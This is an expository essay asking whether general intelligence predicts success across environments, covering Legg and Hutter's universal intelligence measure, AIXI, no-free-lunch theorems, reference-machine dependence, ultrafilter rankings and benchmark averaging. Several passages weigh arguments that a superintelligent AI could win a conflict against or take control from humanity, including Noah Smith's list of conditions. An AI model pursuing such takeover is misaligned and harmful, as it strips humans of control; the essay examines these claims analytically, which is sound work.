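# Does General Intelligence Predict Success Across Varied Environments?

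## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of task, not just one. Many arguments about advanced AI rest on the claim that an agent with more general intelligence will achieve its goals in most situations, even when someone is trying to stop it. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a chimpanzee or a chess program.

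Writers usually support the claim with an analogy. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory article on the risks of AI, argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and would still win if all the world's chimpanzees banded together and matched humans in number. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, use chess, where modern programs beat the best human players without the game ever becoming close. Adler's review of the book explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think such a result is easy to foresee because anyone can guess that you will lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, even though nobody can guess which moves it will play. The idea had reached the general news by September 2026, when the MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS News that humans were close to being outsmarted by superintelligence (*Humans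 are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

People who agree that "the more intelligent agent succeeds" may mean different things by it. Some treat it as a definition, on which intelligence simply is success over many environments. Others mean it as a forecast that an agent with a high average on measured tasks will also do well on tasks nobody has measured yet. The chimpanzee and chess comparisons support a third reading, the contest claim that the more capable of two agents tends to beat the other. The definition needs no evidence because it only fixes how a word is used, but the forecast and the contest claim need different kinds of evidence. For example, a pupil's marks in nine subjects may predict the mark in a tenth very well but be little help in predicting who wins when two pupils play tennis.

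### Intelligence as success

The best-known version of the definition comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected definitions that psychologists had offered over a century and drew a single definition from their common features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is a situation that responds to the agent's actions and returns a score. In their formal version, the score is built from rewards between 0 and 1.

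Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" averages $0.50 a round and a player who always guesses "two" averages $0.25. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the "two" player averages $0.81 and the "one" player $0.18. A learner who watches the coins and switches to whichever guess has been earning more will, after enough rounds, average close to $0.50 with the fair coins and close to $0.81 with the biased ones. Across the two environments, the learner averages about $0.65 a round, the "two" player $0.53 and the "one" player $0.34. The learner is the most generally capable of the three but does not beat the best fixed rule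 in either environment.

The definition leaves open how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, whatever those turn out to be. They apply this view even to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If the machine scores highly, then by definition it works well over a wide range of environments, and they do not care how. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same view in their book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They argue that just as an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, whether it is a rocket or a hamster in a wheel, an intelligence is anything that predicts events and steers them towards some outcome. Stockfish does the steering, but only within chess.

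Defining intelligence by results requires deciding which results count. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that intelligence so defined is just power. A person who loses both legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments but does not seem to have become less intelligent, so *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes calling the quantity "competence" instead. A defender of Legg and Hutter can answer that their agent only sends signals, so its legs are part of the environment, and losing them puts the same agent in a harder environment. This answer is formally consistent, but it means that we must decide where the agent ends and its environment begins before we can infer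 its intelligence from its achievements.

### Whether "because it was intelligent" explains anything

If intelligence is defined as success across many environments, it cannot also explain that success. Saying that an agent does well nearly everywhere "because it is highly intelligent" only repeats that it does well nearly everywhere.

The blogger XiXiDu made this objection in a 2012 LessWrong post, *The Futility of Intelligence*, using two exercises. The first deletes the words about intelligence from the statement that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so conquer the world. The remaining claim, that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, gives the reader just as much information. The second replaces "intelligence" with "magic", and the sentence still supports the same predictions. XiXiDu concluded that people use the word "intelligence"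 as an explanation when it doesn't describe a mechanism.

Yvain, a pen name of the blogger Scott Alexander, replied in the comments that "The cheetah will win because it is very fast" does explain something, since a cheetah might also win a race through a head start or because the other animals were not trying. Likewise, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons as the reason. Neither explanation has to describe muscles or synapses to be informative. An explanation is empty when it only restates what it is supposed to explain, and Yvain's point was that "fast" and "intelligent" are not restatements of "won".

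Whether that is right depends on how we know the winner was fast, or intelligent. We can time a cheetah before the race, but as another commenter in the same discussion pointed out, a general's skill is harder to measure. A general might win four seemingly even battles in a row and credit his genius, but among generals of exactly equal skill, one in sixteen would do as well by chance. Yvain answered that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, four wins should make us about 93% confident of skill. The exact figure is 16/17, or about 94%, and it assumes that a skilled general never loses. If a skilled general has a 70% chance of winning each battle, our confidence falls to 79%. If it is also true that only one general in ten is that skilled, it falls to 30%, which makes four wins weak evidence of skill.

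Yvain had a better suggestion, which was to judge the general's intelligence by grades at West Point, skill at chess and wargames, and reputation among other generals, rather than by battles. This avoids circular reasoning. Intelligence explains a victory when the evidence for the intelligence comes from somewhere other than that victory, and when ability in those other areas goes with ability in battle. The second condition is the forecast, and the commenter doubted it, suspecting that generalship and chess have little in common.

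XiXiDu's *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* makes a narrower complaint. It concedes that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but argues that nobody can use it to work out how large an AI's advantage would be, or how probable. The cheetah example does not help here, because speed is measured in metres per second and a known difference in speed gives a margin of victory. Yvain argued for a large advantage from large gaps that we already know. A dog would make a terrible general, even if someone tried to teach it strategy, and so, to decreasing degrees, would a chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. They would also be bad at chess, politics and cooking. Yvain expected the pattern to continue above the human level. It may, but these examples show only that some gaps are big enough to decide almost everything, not how to tell how big a particular gap is.

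The reasoning can also become circular unnoticed when a writer defines superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI that surpasses humanity in military capacity would win a war against it more or less by definition, so the only uncertainty left is whether anyone will build one. The petition that CBS News quotes uses a different standard, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Concluding that such an AI would win a conflict requires a further inference, which could be wrong.

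### Correlation and what it leaves over

The forecast is a statistical claim, and the basic tool for testing it is correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a population. At 1, the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, a straight-line forecast of one score from the other is no help. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander (2023) reports that verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strengths of people's left and right hands correlate at 0.76. Alexander argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations, and that "intelligence" is about as respectable a concept as "strength".

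Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. The square of 0.72 is about 0.52, so a straight-line prediction of verbal scores from mathematics scores explains about 52% of the variance in verbal scores and leaves 48% unexplained. A correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, though it is easy to misread as half.

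Suppose someone picks two students at random and guesses that the one with the higher mathematics score also has the higher verbal score. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 makes this guess right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That improvement is useful to someone making many such guesses, but the guess is still wrong for almost one pair in four.

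The gap also appears at the extremes. Alexander reports that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to be surprised that the world's best chess player scored no higher than some professors at the local university, and also reasonable to be surprised that a person selected for chess alone scored in the top 1% on a different test.

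A correlation found in one population also may not hold in another. Psychologists can show that a test has predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast outcomes that were not used to calculate them, but this evidence applies to people like those they tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make this point about language models, which can beat the average person on IQ tests. In people, such scores may go with a wider set of abilities, but we have to test machines to find out whether the same is true of them.

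### Where a contest differs

An agent's result in a contest depends on what its rivals do and what resources each side has, whereas a student's verbal score does not depend on other students' efforts to lower it. Noah Smith, in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, bets that today's AI could defeat humans and take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. An agent can lack robots and factories however well it scores on cognitive tasks. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects for a similar reason to comparing our prospects with those of gorillas. Anyone who makes that comparison still has to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how those accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it.

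It is also not obvious that the chimpanzee example reflects a general rule. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* reports no known pattern of smarter animals consistently wiping out less smart animals that threaten them, or of the smartest animal in an area controlling its ecosystem. It tentatively proposes a qualitative divide, with humans alone on one side, and allows that a similar divide could separate us from future AI. If so, the human case supports the claim that an agent across such a divide wins, but gives little support to the claim that the smarter agent wins.

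### Two agents and four tasks

Both the forecast and the contest claim describe agents as more or less capable, as though we could always rank them, but we can only do so sometimes. Alexander observes that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by any test anyone would think of, so it doesn't matter how much weight we give grip or boxing. Between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, one man may box better and the other lift more, and then there may be no fact about who is stronger. The following example shows the same difficulty with numbers, where 1.0 is a perfect score and 0.0 is complete failure.

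| Agent | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Specialist | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Which of these two agents is more capable depends on how the tasks are weighted. The plain average is 0.6 for the generalist and 0.625 for the specialist, but it gives each task a quarter of the weight, and someone who cared mostly about task D would not choose the specialist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such weighting is arbitrary for general intelligence. There are too many possible goals and environments, and for any scheme that sorts and weights them, someone can propose another that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. MIRI expects weaker AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so their scores would look more like the specialist's than the generalist's.

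## Averaging over all possible environments

Whether the generalist or the specialist ranks higher in the last table depends on which four tasks are included and how much each one counts. Averaging an agent's score over every possible environment removes the choice of tasks, but the weights still have to be chosen. With equal weights, every agent gets the same score. Giving simple environments more weight does separate the agents, but which environments count as simple depends on the choice of programming language, and that choice can reverse the ranking.

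### Equal weights

In the smallest useful case, an environment is a string of three bits, and the agent sees the first two and guesses the third. There are eight such strings and sixteen possible rules for guessing, because a rule assigns a guess of 0 or 1 to each of the four openings 00, 01, 10 and 11.

If the eight strings count equally, each of the sixteen rules is right exactly half the time. Two strings begin with 00, namely 000 and 001, so either guess after 00 is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds for the other three openings. "Repeat the last bit", "predict the opposite of the last bit" and a rule chosen at random are therefore each right for four of the eight strings.

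The same is true of longer strings. After 99 zeros in a row, the string that continues with a 0 has the same weight as the string that continues with a 1, so the zeros are no evidence about what comes next. An agent that learns from experience therefore has no advantage over one that ignores it.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one in 1997 for optimisation, the search for the input that gives the best output. Every method has the same average performance over all possible problems, so a method that beats another on some problems must do worse than it on others. Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* extends the result to agents that act. If environments are finite, never return to the same state, and are weighted equally whenever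 they have the same number of states, then every agent earns the simple average of the possible rewards. The no-return condition matters because an agent that keeps coming back to the same lever can learn whether pulling it brings a reward.

The tie disappears when some strings count more than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each get a weight of 1/4, and the other six strings get 1/12 each.

| String | Equal weight | Uneven weight | "Repeat the last bit" is |
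|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 | right |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong |
| 011 | 1/8 | 1/12 | right |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/12 | right |
| 101 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong |
| 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 | wrong |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | right |

"Repeat the last bit" is now right 2/3 of the time, and no rule does better. "Say the opposite" is right 1/3 of the time, and "always guess 0" is still right 1/2 of the time. The results differ from before only because the world now tends to carry on as it began, which favors "repeat the last bit."

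### What follows for general intelligence

Hernández-Orallo, in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, explains that if every output is equally likely, general intelligence is impossible, because no method can beat any other on average. But this is a strange assumption, since it describes a world that is mostly noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 100 bits have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short descriptions. People live in a world with regular patterns, such as dropped objects falling and seasons returning, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't limit how well an agent can do there or how far one agent can outdo another.

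They do rule out proving by logic alone that a more capable agent will succeed at most tasks. If "most" counts every conceivable task equally, the claim is false, so anyone who makes it has to say something about what the tasks are like.

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, called the theorems uninteresting as they stand. No program can do well in every environment, but a program only needs to do well in most. He worried that a stronger claim might be true, that a generalist always does poorly compared with a specialist. In a toy model, an agent has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored between 0 and 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. If agents scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided agent is the best one to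 build. If combining a social specialist and a spatial specialist in one brain then gives only (21, 21, 5), the result has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone.

The numbers are invented, and Armstrong suggested several ways they could be wrong, though he had mild doubts about each. Engineers might connect specialists into a good generalist, but people and computers already work together awkwardly. They might build an agent that is good at writing specialised programs, but writing programs for any purpose may itself require general understanding. Or they might approximate the ideal agent AIXI, discussed below, but approximations had not got far. The doubt about programming now looks weakest, since language models write working programs for a very wide range of purposes.

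In the comments, Wei Dai objected that humans learn to be chemical engineers and programmers, yet evolution never produced a species with a specialised mind for either job. That is hard to explain if building a general mind and letting it specialise is a bad method. Armstrong replied that humans are poor general intelligences by any measure that isn't centred on humans, and that a little understanding and planning may simply be enough to achieve a lot. These positions are compatible, because human success is evidence about the tasks that come up on Earth, and most tasks that can be defined mathematically never do.

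### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula that avoids the tie. They had to use unequal weights anyway. There are infinitely many environments, and if each had the same weight above zero, the weights would add up to infinity. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Computable means that a program could calculate the environment's probabilities, so random environments such as a coin toss can be included. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity,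 the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its program, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

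Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If a test question asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four terms and gives 58. People who answer 10 are assuming that simple patterns are more likely, and agents that assume the same score higher under these weights. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. For example, a complex environment is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

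In a passage that the paper's reviewers discouraged, Hibbard objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this measure are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, and one could argue that they should count for more.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, gets a very low score. It receives a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue receives little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A learner that also remembers its previous action ranks higher still, because it can succeed in an environment that only rewards alternating between "up" and "down".

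By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

The agent that performs best on average can still fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. AIXI would presumably say yes. Legg and Hutter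 accept this because, for them, intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A does well in the first environment and badly in the second, while agent B does decently in the first and perfectly in the second.

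| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total if they cost 3 and 5 bits | Total if they cost 5 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.144 |

A leads in the first case. If the code lengths swap, B leads by a wide margin, although neither agent's behavior has changed. A is ahead by 0.3 in environment 1 and behind by 0.9 in environment 2, so A leads overall only if environment 1 has more than three times the weight of environment 2. When code lengths are whole numbers of bits, this requires environment 1's program to be at least two bits shorter.

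The choice of reference machine can change which of two environments has the shorter code, because a reference machine is in effect a programming language, and different languages make different things easy to write. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a language like Lisp, built around lists, gives short programs and hence large weights to environments made of lists. Prolog similarly favours environments made of logical rules.

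The choice of language hardly matters for some purposes, because any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other. Switching machines therefore changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the translator. A program that predicts a sequence by favouring simple explanations will make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes if it uses the "wrong" machine, and these become negligible over a long sequence. But Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that no such guarantee can exist for AIXI. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get evidence against a bad assumption about actions it hasn't taken.

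Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to make AIXI behave as badly as they like. They pick any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and build a machine that gives about half the total weight to one special environment. This environment looks normal as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever, which they call hell. They can set the remaining weights so that AIXI initially assigns 99% probability to this environment. Acting then has an expected reward below 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every other environment. Doing nothing has a higher expected reward unless prospects are very poor, so AIXI does nothing. It never learns that hell doesn't exist, because doing nothing produces the same observations whether or not it does.

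Measured with an ordinary machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The choice of machine can also skew the measure itself. A machine can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to full reward or none, so that agents score above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that action. Leike and Hutter show that, with the right machine, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. They also show that agents with a fixed lifespan all get the same score, as in the no-free-lunch result, if the machine scrambles every action with random bits before it takes effect. They call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", which is striking because Hutter invented AIXI and helped invent the measure.

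Hibbard had already made a similar point with a much shorter proof. For any environment, such as chess, there is a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other program starts with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent's universal intelligence on this machine is half its chess result plus less than 1/1,000, so Deep Blue would rank near the top.

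Tyson comes out ahead of Alexander's grandmother whatever the weights, but every ranking of agents over all computable environments depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If one agent outscores another in some environment, the two must act differently at some point, and there is a computable environment that gives full reward for the lower scorer's choice at that point and nothing for the higher scorer's.

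### Replies

These machines are contrived, so an obvious reply is to require a natural one. In 2007 Legg and Hutter already accepted that changing the machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to define "simple" or "natural" without already having a machine to measure it on. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one in advance by weighting each machine according to how easily the others can simulate it, and looking for weights that stay stable. Leike and Hutter report that no stable weights exist.

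They also consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine have short translators for each other, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The requirement also isn't very strict, because with the 99% figure above, the machine that makes AIXI do nothing needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine it was built from.

Restricting the environments works better. Leike and Hutter note an exception for environments where the agent can always return to any situation it has left, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead over time, its performance approaches the best possible whatever weights it started with. This result doesn't cover the thirteenth banknote or any other irreversible mistake. Another approach is to force the agent to explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does this and, on any reference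 machine, eventually performs about as well on average as its situation allows. But it must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent can meet it by entering a trap where little reward is left to miss.

Other proposals put knowledge of our world into the weights on purpose. Hibbard recommends using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numerical programs describe the physical world well. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble reality, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Hernández-Orallo instead describes a scheme that gives equal weight to each level of difficulty and, within a level, to each possible solution. An agent then scores well by mastering many kinds of solution.

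The proposals that borrow from the physical world seem the most promising, for the same reason that "repeat the last bit" won in the uneven example. But they give up the original aim, because a measure tuned to our world shows only who is capable here, and we have to know a good deal about our world to build it.

### Running the test

Nobody can compute K exactly, so any actual test has to approximate it. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built an early one, the C-test, from letter puzzles in 1998. One item is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", and the answer is "g" because two sequences alternate. Each puzzle's complexity rating comes from a search for the shortest program that generates it. Rating a single program of 15 symbols meant running more than 2 trillion others. People who took the test got plausible results, but Legg and Hutter objected that it only tests prediction, whereas an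 agent in the world has to act and explore.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test meant for any agent, whether human, animal, machine or extraterrestrial. Legg and Veness built another test, which avoids calculating complexity by generating environments from random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols. Each additional random bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs appear more often and get more weight without a separate calculation. One bit of each program determines whether all its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

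They ran six programs through the test, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In the longest episodes, which lasted 100,000 steps, the ranking matched their expectations. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that a computer can run, scored highest. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learns slowly. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or swapping the order of observation and reward, did not affect the overall pattern.

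This is mild evidence that a machine not chosen to favor particular programs gives sensible rankings. Legg and Veness call the result one data point, though they find it encouraging that this was the first and only machine they tried. The variations were small changes to BF, and a test on a very different language would be more informative. Also, "sensible" here means that the scores matched the designers' existing opinions of these six programs.

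Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple program the same kind of test in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), and the people did no better than the program. That result is harder to defend as sensible. According to Legg and Veness, each environment in the test has three, six or nine states, and random draws determine which action leads from which state to which. Reward and punishment move through the states along a fixed random path. Each environment's estimated complexity depends on how far gzip, a file-compression program, can shrink a description of it. The program that took the test was tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each state.

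Q-learning with a small table cannot hold a conversation or find its way across a town. A test that scores it level with people doesn't help forecast which will do better at such tasks, and most people want a measure of general capability to provide that forecast. Someone who takes the definition literally could still accept the result. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

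The test's design may explain why people and algorithms scored about the same. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. In a world of nine states with random connections, a small table can hold almost everything worth knowing, and a program can fill it in without the boredom or slips that affect people. States recur, so learning still helps. But people bring a lifetime's knowledge of objects, causes and other people, which is useless when the connections are random. The tie is therefore weak evidence about whether people are generally capable, because this sample of environments left out most of the regularities that human ability depends on.

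### Environments as voters

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) combines environments without weights by treating each one as a voter on which of two agents is more intelligent. (This Alexander is an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, not the blogger.) An environment votes for whichever agent earns more total reward there, or for a tie if they earn the same. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so in the two-environment example above each agent gets one vote, although B's lead in environment 2 is three times A's lead in environment 1. Samuel Alexander defends ignoring the size of the lead by noting that every environment has a twin that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger. This means the size of a lead partly depends on the units of reward.

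Counting votes is subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual voters' rankings into one overall ranking. Two seemingly mild requirements are that the overall ranking should place X above Y if every voter does, and that its order of X and Y should depend only on how voters rank those two. Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters and at least three options, the only rules that meet both requirements are dictatorships, in which one voter always decides. Here the options are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal", and a dictator would be a single environment whose results settle every comparison.

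Reward in a single deterministic environment would be a bad measure of intelligence. Whatever the environment and the agent, a second agent could earn exactly the same reward by ignoring everything it observes and playing back the first agent's moves from a list, so the two would score as equally intelligent.

With infinitely many voters, rules without a dictator exist. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, a collection of sets of environments that count as winning blocs. Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc, as is the overlap of two winning blocs. If we split the environments into two groups, exactly one is a winning bloc. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more form a winning bloc. These comparisons cannot form a cycle, because if A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, A beats C on their overlap, which is also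 a winning bloc.

Mathematicians can prove that such ultrafilters exist but cannot write one down, so nobody can use this method to compare two actual agents. Samuel Alexander's proof about teams shows a more basic problem. Suppose that A does well in environments whose first observation is an even number, and B in those where it is odd. A team that looks at the first observation and then acts as A or B accordingly does well in both. A weighted average would normally put the team above both members. The ultrafilter method rates it exactly as intelligent as one of them, because either the even environments or the odd ones determine the result and the others have no effect.

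The same happens with any division into a finite number of groups, since one group always determines the result. The method has no dictator, but an agent gains nothing by doing well in more kinds of environment, which is most of what people mean by calling an agent general. Samuel Alexander grants that real intelligence is less monolithic than these comparisons. He also observes that a contrived reference machine could have much the same effect on Legg and Hutter's measure, by giving the odd environments so little weight that the team scores about the same as A.

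Voting does not remove the need for a choice either. Suppose an agent stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments can include punishments, stopping protects what the agent has earned but gives up any chance of more. Whether that is the smarter policy depends on how much risk we want the agent to take. Samuel Alexander expects many such hidden choices and suggests that picking an ultrafilter makes all of them at once. But this method needs infinitely many environments, and any real test has a finite number.

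## How the choice of average changes the ranking

An agent's rank on a finite list of tasks depends on both the weights and the formula that combines the scores. The generalist in the first section's table scored 0.6 on each of four tasks, and the specialist scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Common formulas for combining these scores give opposite rankings.

| Summary | Generalist | Specialist | Leader |
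|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.625 | Specialist |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.75 | Specialist |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.00 | Generalist |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.00 | Generalist |
| Mean with task D counted twice | 0.60 | 0.50 | Generalist |

The median of four scores is halfway between the middle two. The specialist's median would still be 0.75 if it scored 0.5 on task D instead of 0. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. To tie on the geometric mean, the specialist would need to score about 0.26 on task D.

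One formula, the generalised mean, covers all of these except the median:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores and p is a number that the evaluator chooses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls p a compensability exponent because it sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The generalist's result is 0.6 whatever p is. The specialist's is 0.625 when p is 1, 0.46 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0 or less. The two results are equal when p is about 0.89, so lowering p slightly from 1 is enough to reverse the ranking.

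The choice of average also changes the ranking of real systems. Fourati reprints the scores of four language models from late 2025 on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. GPT-5.1 has a higher mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5, but a lower geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal comes from one test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric mean too, 46.2 to 42.7. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on 16 of the 17 tests, leads on both averages.

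The right formula depends on how the scores will be used. If someone picks one of the four tasks at random and pays the agent its score, the ordinary mean gives the expected payment, and the specialist is the better choice. If a project needs all four tasks to succeed, and the scores are independent chances of success, the generalist completes the project 13% of the time and the specialist never does. Armstrong's toy model made the second kind of assumption when it multiplied three abilities to get an agent's power.

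### Putting different tests on one scale

Tests often use different units, so evaluators divide each score by a baseline system's score before averaging. Suppose system X scores 20 and 10 on two tests, while system Y scores 10 and 20. With Y as the baseline, X's ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.25, which makes X look 25% better than Y. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so Y looks 25% better than X. Dividing by a baseline gives more weight to the tests on which the baseline system did badly.

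In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so X and Y tie whichever is the baseline. Changing the baseline multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

A ranking that doesn't depend on the baseline can still be wrong for a particular user. If one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each, both computers have a geometric mean of 10 seconds. But someone who runs each program once waits 101 seconds on the first computer and 20 on the second.

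AI researchers faced these problems for years with Atari video games. In the 2010s, a collection of 57 games became a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error. Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers used a human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for the score of a human tester. In some games, a fast and accurate program could score many times what the tester did. A score of 100,000% in one game adds about 1,750 percentage points to the mean over 57 games, while scoring 100% in each of the other 56 adds only 98 in total. A program could therefore have a mean far above the human level and still play most of the games very badly. The median limits the effect of one huge score, but it would not change if the 28 lowest scores all fell to zero.

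In 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented Agent57, the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Its designers judged it on its worst games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points. MuZero, another DeepMind program, had higher mean and median scores but beat the human benchmark in only 51 games.

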